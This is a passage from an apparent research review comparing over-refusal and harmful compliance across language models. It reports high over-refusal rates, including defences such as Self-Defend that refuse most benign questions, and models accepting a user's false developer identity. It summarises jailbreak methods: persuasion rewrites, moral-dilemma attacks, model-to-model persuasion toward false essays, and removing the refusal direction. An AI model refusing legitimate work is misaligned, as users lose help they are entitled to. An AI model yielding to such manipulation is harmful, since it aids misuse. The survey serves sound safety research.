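| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 22 |

The models completed 82.8% of the legitimate tasks and carried out 9.5% of the harmful requests. Models that completed more legitimate tasks were hardly more likely to carry out harmful ones. The rank correlation, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.15, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 30 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every legitimate task and carried out none of the harmful requests, so the trade-off is avoidable on these tasks.

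The harmful requests were easy to recognise, however, because they stated their purpose openly. The legitimate tasks also measure over-refusal only loosely. A model failed if it refused, asked for clarification or entered the wrong account number, so we can't count all 49 of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures as refusals. Bonás and colleagues point out that the two requests in a pair differ in more than their purpose.

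### Claims that a model cannot check

In the main part of their experiment, Bonás and colleagues tested models on 108 clearly wrongful requests, with and without a sentence claiming that somebody had already approved them. Under a system prompt that told the models to refuse unethical requests, the claim raised the rate of harmful action from 2.4% to 3.8%. Under a neutral system prompt, it raised the rate from 12.3% to 15.1%.

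In the threshold model, both increases correspond to a framing shift of only 0.1 to 0.2. This figure is rough because it pools 30 very different models. A false claim of approval also could do little to justify these requests, because a bribe doesn't look legitimate even when approved. Such a claim could matter more for a dual-use request, where approval might be the only difference between proper use and misuse.

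Honest users also state their purpose, and doing so may make a model more likely to refuse. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (*Defensive Refusal Bias*, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students sent to language models while protecting live computer systems against professional attackers in a cyber defence competition. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, and 11.6% of the rest.

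Students may have explained themselves mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would produce a difference in refusal rates even if the models ignored the explanation. Campbell and colleagues therefore rephrased refused requests without the explanation, and the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this fall may be chance, because a refused request sometimes succeeds when repeated. The three models tested also date from 2024. Still, the result suggests that a truthful explanation can make a model more likely to refuse, perhaps because people trying to misuse models often give similar explanations.

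Claims of authorisation were associated with slightly more harmful compliance in one of these two studies and more over-refusal in the other. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show that any single model has both problems.

A model might try to solve the problem by testing the person who makes the claim. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, September 2026), a user claimed to have helped develop each model. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 all rejected the bare claim. The user then asked each model to write a test that would distinguish a real developer from anyone else.

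Claude declined because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but concluded that good answers could show only knowledge, not identity. The other three wrote a test, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer. Abbas and Xu had prepared those answers from public information about the models and general engineering knowledge. The models had no independent evidence about the user, so the tests showed only whether the answers sounded convincing.

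Accepting the false identity didn't visibly give the user any new access. Qwen and Mistral wrote that developer status would not change what they disclosed or which tools they could use. Llama began making unsupported claims about its own hidden settings, but it still refused to provide passwords and server details. The evidence is strongest for Llama, because Abbas and Xu requested protected information from it. For Qwen and Mistral, they had only the models' descriptions of what they would do. This case study covered five models and one type of conversation, so it can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

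### Credentials that a model can check

A model can verify a password, unlike a claim, by comparing it with the correct one. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses passwords in PasswordEval, a test with 500 scenarios. The system prompt contains a secret, such as the special ingredient in a recipe, and a password that the user must give before the model reveals the secret. Each scenario has one request with the correct password and one without it, so the test measures both wrongful disclosure and wrongful refusal under the same rule.

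Sam and colleagues repeated the test with both requests inside a fixed jailbreak text. The table gives the share of requests each model handled correctly.

| Model | No password, plain | Valid password, plain | No password, jailbreak | Valid password, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.4% | 100% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 94.8% | 40.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 95.4% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
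| Qwen-3 14B | 94.4% | 92.6% | 15.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both kept the secret perfectly when nobody attacked them, but the jailbreak text caused opposite failures. GPT-4o still disclosed nothing without a password, but it withheld the secret from most users who had given the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to accept valid passwords but disclosed the secret or the password to most users who hadn't given one. These two models appear to show a trade-off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all four measures, so the task doesn't require one.

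GPT-4o's 37.8% is a poor estimate of how it would treat honest users, who wouldn't normally put a valid password inside a jailbreak. Its 83.4% on plain requests is more relevant. Some of the failures on plain requests may not have been refusals, because a response counted as correct only if it contained the secret word for word and didn't repeat the password. The secrets were also harmless, and developers may have trained their models more thoroughly to protect dangerous information.

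Sam and colleagues conclude that software outside the model should check passwords and control access to sensitive information. Abbas and Xu recommend that outside software also verify identity. A user's arguments can't change the result of an outside check, which would also avoid GPT-4o's mistake of rejecting a correct password.

### Why a credential can relax the trade-off

If a model refuses 20% of the honest people who send a dual-use request, it will help 80% of the dishonest people who send exactly the same text. Letting people state a purpose doesn't change this, because a dishonest person can copy whatever statement works.

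Now suppose 80% of the honest people and only 5% of the dishonest people have a credential. A service that answers only credential holders still refuses 20% of the honest people, but it helps 5% of the dishonest ones instead of 80%.

Suppose a model complies only with people who hold a credential. If a share h of honest people and a share a of dishonest people hold it, over-refusal is 1 − h, harmful compliance is a, and Youden's J is h − a. For identical texts without a credential, J is always zero. A credential is useful to the extent that honest people can get it more easily than dishonest people can. A sentence stating a purpose doesn't have this advantage, because anyone can type it.

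Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that a service check users' credentials before giving them information in sensitive categories. The required credential might be proof of identity for moderate risks and a biosafety certificate for the most dangerous biology. Most information would remain open to everyone. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested the full system.

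The effect of verification depends on what the service did before. If it previously refused a category of requests, offering verification can only reduce over-refusal, and harmful compliance need not rise much if the credential is hard to obtain dishonestly. If it previously answered everyone, requiring verification makes misuse harder but also blocks honest people who can't or won't verify themselves. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but the burden would fall almost entirely on people interested in biology. Researchers in countries without a recognised certificate could lose access altogether. Linking questions to real identities also creates a privacy risk.

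Developers already use context they can check in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. OpenAI has its classifiers refuse fewer requests from defenders it has vetted, but still restricts requests that could enable real harm. Anthropic runs a similar programme, which has had three levels of access since October 2026. Vetting establishes who someone is and perhaps where they work, but not what they will do with an answer, so an approved user with bad intentions, or a thief using that person's account, would still get through.

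## Moral argument and sustained persuasion

Most services have no credential to check, and a user whose request fails can go on arguing. Zeng, Lin and colleagues ran an early large test of whether persuasion works in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024). They collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and other fields, and had a language model use them to rewrite harmful requests. GPT-3.5 refused 42 plainly worded requests covering 14 kinds of harm, but persuasive versions succeeded for every kind. The persuasive versions worked most often for fraud and other illegal activity and less often for hate and violence, perhaps because existing guidelines define hate and violence more clearly.

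A second experiment compared five models on 50 harmful requests. Each trial used up to 40 persuasive versions of a request, so three trials allowed up to 120 attempts at each request. The attack success rate here is the share of requests for which the judge, GPT-4, gave at least one answer the highest harm score.

### Were the most cautious models the hardest to persuade?

Models that refuse plainly harmful prompts more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Deniz and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.84 in 2026. If the same caution protects against persuasion, the models that over-refuse most should be the hardest to persuade. Zeng and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, but Cui and colleagues tested the same model families on OR-Bench.

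| Model persuaded | Success, 3 trials | Success, 10 trials | Model in OR-Bench | Refuses harmless, full set | Refuses harmless, hard subset | Answers toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | Claude 2.1 | 52.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 92% | Same | 16.5% | 87.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 86% | 94% | Same | 2.4% | 38.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 88% | 92% | GPT-4 preview, January 2024 | – | 12.1% | 7.0% |

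The fifth model, Claude Instant 1, also scored 0% after three trials, but OR-Bench has no close match for it.

Each model in the table over-refused less than the one above it and was easier to persuade after three trials, which is exactly the order a trade-off would produce. But the table has only four models, and only the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rows compare identical versions. The sizes of the gaps also fit a trade-off poorly. Claude and Llama 2 both answered almost no toxic prompts and refused most of the hard harmless ones, yet persuasion succeeded on none of the 50 requests with Claude and on 34 with Llama 2.

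Of the two exact matches, Llama 2 refused about seven times as many harmless prompts as GPT-3.5, but this caution gave it little protection against persuasion. After three trials, persuasion had succeeded on 34 requests with Llama 2 and 43 with GPT-3.5. After ten, the counts were 46 and 47, so a patient attacker would have got almost the same help from either model.

The threshold model gives a rough idea of how much caution alone could explain. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 68% success rate against Llama 2 would mean a chance of about 0.9% per attempt. Suppose Llama 2's threshold fell until it refused as many harmless prompts as Claude 2.1, and nothing else changed. The chance per attempt would drop to about 0.03%, and persuasion would succeed on about two of the 50 requests. That is close to Claude's zero, so Claude may have resisted persuasion mainly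 by refusing a great deal. None of the four other attacks that Zeng and colleagues tried succeeded against Claude on more than 4% of requests.

If Llama 2's threshold for refusing rose until it refused as few harmless prompts as GPT-3.5, each attempt would have about a 9% chance of success, and nearly every request would succeed within three trials. The actual chance for GPT-3.5 was about 1.6%, so it must have been better than Llama 2 at distinguishing persuasive harmful requests from harmless ones. These figures are only a guide, because real attempts on the same request aren't independent and Claude 2 may have over-refused more or less than Claude 2.1. Zeng and colleagues offer another explanation for Claude's result, that Anthropic trained it with feedback from an AI model.

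They also suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand arguments better. The evidence in the table is weak, since GPT-4 had complied with only one more request than GPT-3.5 after three trials.

### PHTest and attacks of other kinds

*Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares over-refusal with resistance to jailbreak attacks in 20 models. Its over-refusal test, PHTest, has 3,260 prompts. A program searched for natural-sounding requests that one of three open models was likely to refuse, and people then removed the harmful ones. They labelled 2,069 of the remaining prompts harmless and the other 1,191 controversial. A prompt is controversial if people could reasonably dispute whether it is harmful, or if there is a real chance that it comes from someone with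 a bad purpose.

Labelling prompts as "harmless" or "controversial" separates mistaken refusals from policy choices, because a developer may want its model to refuse controversial prompts. Claude 2.1 refused 70% of the harmless prompts and 87% of the controversial ones. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 34% and 62%, so refusals fell more for harmless prompts than for controversial ones.

An and colleagues report a trade-off between avoiding over-refusal and resisting jailbreaks, which limited even the most advanced models they tested. They also found that many jailbreak defences greatly increased over-refusal, in some cases about threefold. Jailbreaks are closer to manipulation than OR-Bench's plain toxic prompts are, but many involve no persuasion. Llama 2's high over-refusal rate may be partly a selection effect, since Llama 2 7B was one of the three models used to find the prompts.

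### Harm presented as morally necessary

In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific kind of persuasion, in which an attacking model converses with the target and presents the harmful act as the lesser evil in a moral dilemma. They compared this attack with eight existing ones, including the single-message persuasion attack of Zeng and colleagues.

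| Model | Moral dilemma | Single persuasive message | Most successful existing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 87% | 0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 0% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 3% | 49% |
| Vicuna 13B | 52% | 6% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 0% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 16% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 3% | 37% |

The single persuasive message did far worse here than in the original study, where its success rate reached 88% on GPT-4. The two studies used different harmful requests and scored the answers differently, and such choices can change the results a lot. With another set of harmful requests, the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 20% of the time instead of 3%, so neither study's figures measure a fixed property of the model.

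Caution with plain requests again poorly predicted resistance to the moral dilemma. On OR-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B refused 31% of the hard harmless prompts and answered 9% of the toxic ones. Two versions of GPT-4o refused 7% and 13% of the harmless prompts and answered 15% and 14% of the toxic ones. Llama was stricter on both sets, but the moral dilemma worked on it much more often than on GPT-4o.

### Does ethical reasoning create the weakness?

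Chua and colleagues argue that models are vulnerable because they can weigh moral trade-offs. A model that can help a doctor think through a hard choice can also follow an argument that ends in a harmful answer. They built dilemmas from four ethical theories (utilitarianism, care ethics, virtue ethics and deontology) and got high success rates with all of them, ranging from 46% to 79% across three models.

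They also examined the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B. In its early layers, a harmful dilemma produced activity associated with refusal, much as a plain harmful request did. That activity weakened in the middle layers, where the internal states for harmful and harmless dilemmas became similar. Complete overlap would be the extreme case of the threshold model, and Chua and colleagues likewise conclude that a model that can only comply or refuse faces an unavoidable trade-off on these requests.

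The overlap helps explain why the attack works, but it doesn't show that moral reasoning is the cause. All four kinds of dilemma used the same persistent, adaptive attacker, so persistence may explain their similar success. A better test would keep the length and pressure of the conversation but remove the moral content. The other conversational attacks come closest to this, and at least one of them did better than the moral dilemma on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Vicuna.

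More reasoning did not consistently make models more vulnerable either. When Chua and colleagues prompted two models to reason step by step, the moral dilemma's success rate rose from 66% to 73% on Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 44% to 36% on Mistral 7B. Among the OpenAI models, success rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which fits the argument. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later and capable model, had the lowest rate. The results support the narrower claim that moral argument is one effective way to pressure a model and that a well-trained model can resist it.

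### How ERR is trained

Chua and colleagues propose a defence, Ethical Reasoning Robustness (ERR), that gives the model an alternative to refusing. When practical help would cause harm, the model should explain the ethical issues without giving usable steps. Otherwise it should help as usual. The training examples come from scenarios produced by the moral-dilemma attack. Llama 3.1 8B generated the reasoning and target answers for both a harmful set, where the model should explain, and a harmless set, where it should help.

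ERR adds two parts to the model. The first is a gate, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at layer 12, before harmful and harmless dilemmas become hard to distinguish. It outputs a number g between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the user wants something harmful. The second part is a set of adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's weights, in layers 16 to 31. The gate controls how strongly they act:

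adjusted weights = W₀ + (g + ε) · (α/r) · BA

W₀ stands for the original weights, BA for the learned addition, and α/r for a constant. The setting ε is a minimum strength. If g and ε are both zero, the model behaves exactly as it did before training.

Chua and colleagues first train only the gate to separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones, with a penalty whenever g is above zero on a harmless example. They then freeze the gate and train the adapters to produce the target answers. Training both parts together would let the model reduce its training error by closing the gate, which would switch the defence off.

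They tested one version trained as described and another trained on full attack conversations. The next table also includes Circuit Breaker, an earlier defence that alters a model's internal representations. FalseReject is another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and defence | Moral dilemma succeeds | Single persuasive message succeeds | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, PHTest | Over-refusal, FalseReject |
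|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 66% | 20% | 7% | 3% | 42% |
| Llama, Circuit Breaker | 13% | 14% | 2% | 58% | 93% |
| Llama, ERR | 1% | 0% | 14% | 27% | 60% |
| Llama, ERR with full conversations | 0% | 0% | 4% | 3% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 44% | 41% | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| Mistral, Circuit Breaker | 11% | 0% | 5% | 32% | 70% |
| Mistral, ERR | 1% | 0% | 6% | 2% | 14% |
| Mistral, ERR with full conversations | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6% | 22% |

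On Llama, the first version of ERR almost eliminated successful attacks but increased over-refusal on all three tests. Training on full conversations removed that increase. Attack success still fell to zero, while over-refusal stayed at 3% on PHTest and fell by more than half on FalseReject. On Mistral, both versions increased over-refusal, and training on full conversations increased it more. Full-conversation training therefore produced a trade-off on Mistral but not on Llama.

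With Circuit Breaker, Llama's over-refusal rate fell from 7% to 2% on XSTest but rose from 3% to 58% on PHTest, so a developer who checked only XSTest would have missed the increase.

ERR was trained on scenarios from the moral-dilemma attack, so its near-perfect resistance to that attack is unsurprising. The fall in attack success for single persuasive messages is more informative, because ERR wasn't trained on them. But neither attack was designed for ERR, and an attacker who knew about the gate might do better. The comparison also lacks a rate for plain harmful requests, so it can't show whether ERR improved discrimination in general or reduced the framing shift.

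The over-refusal figures may understate how often ERR fails to help with harmless requests. If it wrongly treated a harmless request as harmful, it would probably discuss the ethics without giving the help, and a test that looks for refusals could miss this. The three tests also don't concentrate on honest moral dilemmas, which are the requests that a defence against moral argument is most likely to mishandle. The models also lost some ability. With full conversations, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61% to 51%, and Mistral's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 66% to 53%.

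### Five turns of argument between frontier models

Newer and larger models can also give in to argument. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 tried to persuade one another, and copies of themselves, to write one-sided essays against scientific or historical consensus. The six topics were creationism, a flat earth, denial of human-caused climate change, the supposed danger of vaccines, innate racial differences in intelligence, and Holocaust denial. Each of the nine pairings had ten conversations on each topic, 540 in total. The persuading model had five turns, and a conversation counted as a success if the target wrote such an essay in any of them.

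| Target | Grok attacks | Qwen attacks | Opus attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 15% | 17% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5% | 28% | 40% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 58% | 65% | 51% |

Opus was the easiest target for every attacker and the most successful attacker. The topic mattered even more. The targets wrote essays in 53 of 90 conversations about creationism and 49 about a flat earth, but in only 11 about race and intelligence, 10 about vaccines and one about the Holocaust. Some of those low numbers reflect refusals by the attacker. Qwen never made the Holocaust request in its opening message. Grok and Opus usually did, but got no essays in their 60 conversations on the topic.

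The share of conversations that had produced an essay rose from 6% after the first turn to 22% after the second, 26% after the third and 29% at the end, so a one-turn test would have missed about four-fifths of the successes. Some increase is inevitable because the target has five chances to fail. If each turn had an independent 6% chance of success, the total would reach 27% after five turns, but only 12% after two. That is about half of what Nogueira and colleagues observed after two turns, so the attacker's second message had more effect than a repeat of the first would have had.

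A weak attacker also makes a model look safer than it is. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from an older generation, succeeded in 10% of conversations against Qwen3.5-397B, while Opus succeeded in 40%. The target's generation mattered too. Every attacker had an average success rate of at least 78% against Qwen2.5-7B.

Some of these essays may not be harmful compliance. Opus often wrote the essay but insisted on a note that it was one-sided, and Nogueira and colleagues counted this as a success. A debating coach might have a good reason to ask for an essay defending a flat earth, and refusing that request would be over-refusal. The study didn't measure over-refusal, so it can't show whether Opus was easier to persuade or more willing to write one-sided essays. Greater willingness probably explains part of the difference, since Opus wrote almost all the essays produced in the first turn.

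Opus 4.7 refused far more of RefusalBench's benign protein-design prompts than Grok 4.20 did, yet it was much easier to persuade to write the essays. A simple trade-off would predict the opposite. However, the subjects have little in common, and Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology may not affect essays about creationism, so a model's caution in one area may be a poor guide to its resistance to persuasion in another. *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct connection. One of its attacks exploits the training that teaches models to answer benign requests that resemble harmful ones, so reducing over-refusal may itself make models easier to attack.

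## Raising and lowering refusal within one model

A more direct test than comparing different models is to take one model, change how readily it refuses, and measure both errors again.

Researchers can raise or lower a model's refusal without retraining it by using activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state while it runs. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, that state is a list of 2,560 numbers at each layer. If h is the state and v is the vector, the steered state is h + αv, where α sets the strength.

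Arditi et al. (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that a single vector in a model's internal state largely governs refusal. They found it by subtracting the model's average state on harmless requests from its average state on harmful ones. Adding the vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal vector from the open model OLMo-3 7B. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while performance on moral judgments hardly changed (73% compared with 75%).

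### Constitutional adapters

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) compared this refusal vector with small add-ons trained on examples of good conduct. For training, Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Most were stories about AI characters, and the rest were conversations in which an assistant advises someone facing a dilemma. The training included no harmful requests or jailbreaks. A control set of documents was based on a handbook on careful work that did not cover ethics or safety.

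Lowet and Kurzeja trained one add-on on each set and subtracted the control from the other. Side effects of training on synthetic text, such as a change of style, should then mostly cancel. One version of the resulting "constitutional adapter" changes the model's weights:

adjusted weights = W + α(C − K)

W is the original weights, C is the change learned from the constitution documents, and K is the change learned from the control documents. The other version adds a vector at every layer, and the vector's strength depends on the current state.

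They tested Qwen3.5-4B with eight attacks. Four were fixed disguises for a harmful request, two tried many versions of a single message, and two used a conversation in which an attacking model adapted to each reply. The table averages the published rates for the fixed attacks and the conversations. For XSTest, a partial refusal counts as half a refusal.

| Change to the model | Fixed attacks succeed | Multi-turn attacks succeed | Over-refusal, XSTest |
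|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 97% | 5% |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | 13% | 93% | 10% |
| Refusal vector | 11% | 90% | 15% |
| Constitutional adapter, weights | 4% | 67% | 24% |
| Constitutional adapter, vectors | 11% | 67% | 26% |
| Control add-on, weights | 48% | 94% | 9% |
| Control add-on, vectors | 57% | 93% | 4% |

Every defence that reduced attack success also increased over-refusal. Averaged over XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, the refusal vector and both adapters raised refusals by 10 to 18 percentage points. That average understates the change on XSTest, where the adapters made over-refusal about five times as common. The unmodified model already refused 76% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so refusals there could rise by at most 24 points.

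Relative to the over-refusal they caused, the adapters reduced attack success more than the refusal vector did. In the threshold model, lowering the threshold enough to raise XSTest refusals to 24% would cut multi-turn attack success only to about 84%, but the weight adapter cut it to 67%. The refusal vector's results are close to what a lower threshold alone would produce. The adapters' vectors also point in directions unrelated to the refusal vector, so one direction may govern refusal without being the only way to make a model safer.

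When Lowet and Kurzeja varied the strength α, better defence still meant less help with harmless requests for every method. Against multi-turn attacks, the weight adapter had a better trade-off than the refusal vector at every strength they tried. The vector adapter had a better trade-off than the refusal vector only at full strength or above, where it also refused more.

The trade-off also appears across repeated training runs. The three runs of the vector adapter differed mainly in the order of the training documents, but their results varied widely.

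| Vector adapter | Fixed attacks succeed | Multi-turn attacks succeed | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 21% | 81% | 16% | 68% |
| Run 2 | 10% | 65% | 25% | 85% |
| Run 3 | 3% | 56% | 37% | 95% |

Each run that resisted attacks better also refused more harmless prompts on both tests. There are only three runs, but they all use the same model, data and method.

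### What happened when refusals fell

The control add-ons had the opposite effect. They made the model less likely to refuse and easier to attack, although nothing in the control documents concerned refusal. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 76% to 59% with the weight version and to about 28% with the vector version. Fixed attacks succeeded more often, and the success rate of an attack that refines its message over 15 attempts rose from 44% to nearly 100%.

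The pattern had exceptions. XSTest refusals barely changed with the vector version and rose slightly with the weight version. One fixed attack worked less often against the weight version, and multi-turn attacks, which already succeeded almost every time, became slightly less successful.

Lowet and Kurzeja also applied the control add-on in reverse. If the add-on had simply learned to refuse less, reversing it should have made the model more cautious. Instead, the reversed version also weakened the model's defences and increased its compliance, so the add-on should not be treated as a way to adjust the refusal threshold. A more likely explanation is that almost any change to a safety-trained model can damage its safety training. The experiment therefore shows that both errors can change together by accident, which matters to developers who adapt models for unrelated purposes.

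Besides over-refusing, the model with the weight adapter was less useful to honest users on ordinary tasks. The share of programming tasks it solved fell from 46% to about 25%, and its accuracy in using software tools fell from 78% to about 64%. Some of this decline may itself be over-refusal, because a similar adapter, trained directly on the finished chat model, often refused the programming tasks outright.

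Safety instructions in the system prompt had smaller downsides than the adapters but protected less reliably. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments) from a 1908 book about horses between the instructions and one of the fixed attacks. As the gap grew, the instructions lost their effect, and eventually the model did worse with them than without. The adapters, which act on every token, kept working.

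None of the eight attacks specifically tested persuasion or a false claim about the user. The multi-turn attacks come closest, because the attacking model can keep trying over several turns. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attackers who could see inside the adapter and tailor an attack to it. In three other small models, they found similar but generally weaker and less consistent effects.

### Other defences added at run time

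Developers can also add a defence around a model, for instance by rewriting the request or having the model review it before answering. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 such defences on six open models. They used XSTest to count how many unsafe questions each model failed to refuse and how many safe ones it refused.

Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, let through the fewest unsafe questions on five of the six models and the second fewest on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It also caused the most over-refusal on nearly all of the models. The over-refusal figures include only full refusals of safe questions.

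| Model | Unsafe let through, no defence | Unsafe let through, Self-Defend | Safe refused, no defence | Safe refused, Self-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 52.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 17.2% |

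Self-Defend made three models refuse more than half of the safe questions. Mistral refused 99% of the unsafe questions and 81% of the safe ones, which is much worse than greater caution alone would explain. If Self-Defend had changed only Mistral's threshold for refusing, the model would have refused about 18% of the safe questions while refusing the same share of unsafe ones. This estimate is rough, because Mistral refused only one of the 250 safe questions without Self-Defend. But with Self-Defend, Mistral also refused 68% of ordinary requests from real users, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 55% to 1%.

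Defences reduced over-refusal on Gemma, Mistral or Qwen2 in seven cases, and in all seven the model let through more unsafe questions. Some of those increases were only a single question, but others were large. Paraphrasing requests before Gemma answered them reduced its over-refusal from 6.4% to 4.4% but raised the share of unsafe questions it let through from 11% to 21%.

Some defences made both errors worse, so higher over-refusal doesn't show that a defence is working. Retokenization, which splits the text into different word fragments, raised Llama's over-refusal from 4.8% to 25.3% and the share of unsafe questions it let through from 7.5% to 16.5%.

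Zhang and colleagues recommend a perplexity filter, which rejects text with unusual word patterns, as a default for general-purpose assistants because it hardly affects accuracy or speed. This advice is hard to accept because, in their tests, all six models refused more than 40% of ordinary user requests with the filter on, while the share of unsafe questions let through fell by at most 3.5 percentage points. The filter may do better against garbled attack text, its intended target, but all the unsafe questions in the study were plainly worded. The study therefore measures the drawbacks of these defences but not how well they resist manipulation.

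### Methods that reduced both errors

Two other studies report methods that reduced both errors on at least some models. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely a model spreads its attention across the text as it generates a response, and compares this with the spread when it processed the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse, the method weakens or reverses the changes that one layer makes to the model's internal state. The effect depends on what the layer was doing, because the method doesn't use a fixed refusal vector.

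Without the comparison with the prompt, TERM still blocked 94% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, but over-refusal rose from 1.4% to 78%.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that tested the 11 defences, presents a method that retrains the model. The method pushes the internal states behind harmful answers away from their original form, but gives less weight to harmful examples that resemble benign ones. It also trains the model to refuse after it has begun to answer, so that refusal depends less on its initial assessment of the prompt.

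The table gives average attack success and over-refusal before and after each method was applied. The two teams used different attacks and over-refusal tests, so the results can't be used to compare one method with the other.

| Method and model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERM, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
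| TERM, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| TERM, Gemma 2 9B | 69.7% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
| TERM, Gemma 3 4B | 57.3% | 36.7% | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| TERM, Qwen3 14B | 27.3% | 20.9% | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| Retraining, Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 8.6% | 40.3% | 25.4% |
| Retraining, Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 21.0% |
| Retraining, Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 14.8% |

TERM greatly reduced both attack success and over-refusal on its three main models. Attack success fell on all 12 models that Dang and colleagues tested, while over-refusal fell on eight and rose on four. Many of the changes on the additional models were small. Retraining clearly reduced both errors only on Llama. On Mistral it produced the usual trade-off, and on Qwen2.5 it had little effect.

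These results show that a more resistant model need not over-refuse more, at least on these tests. AdaSteer, an earlier steering method that Dang and colleagues used for comparison, also reduced both errors on Llama and Gemma 2. It is less clear how far the gains extend to manipulation. TERM's seven attacks included personas, nested fictional scenarios, ciphers, translation and automatically optimised text. The personas and scenarios involve a kind of false context, but none of the attacks used sustained persuasion or an ordinary lie about who is asking.

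Dang and colleagues also tested TERM only against fixed attacks, using the same prompts against every defence on a given model, and they leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. Lowet and Kurzeja's results suggest that this could matter a great deal. The refusal vector cut the success of fixed attacks from 35% to 11%, but multi-turn attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time. TERM's 3% on Llama may similarly be a poor guide to how often an attacker who can respond to it would succeed.

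The retraining study did include PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly revises its prompt based on the target's replies. Retraining cut PAIR's success rate on Mistral from 59% to 17%, but on Llama, where the overall results looked best, the rate stayed at about 12%. This study had no dedicated persuasion test either.

### Does refusal use all the information a model has?

A model can get better at telling harmful requests from benign look-alikes only if something distinguishes the two, and the 2025 retraining study gives a reason to doubt that anything does. Its team trained simple classifiers to separate harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones, using only the internal states of three models. The classifiers did this well, but they mostly grouped benign look-alikes from OR-Bench with the harmful prompts.

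This shows that classifiers trained on easier cases treat the two kinds of prompt alike, but the models may still have the information to tell them apart. The classifiers' training data contained no look-alikes, so training didn't require them to distinguish killing a person from killing a computer process. A classifier trained on both kinds of prompt might detect a difference that these didn't.

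Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly whether refusal fails to use available information. For 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one acceptable and one not, Reblitz-Richardson copied part of OLMo-3's internal state from one request to the other and measured how far the internal signals for refusal and for moral judgment moved. A score of 1 means that copying this part had the same effect as copying the whole state.

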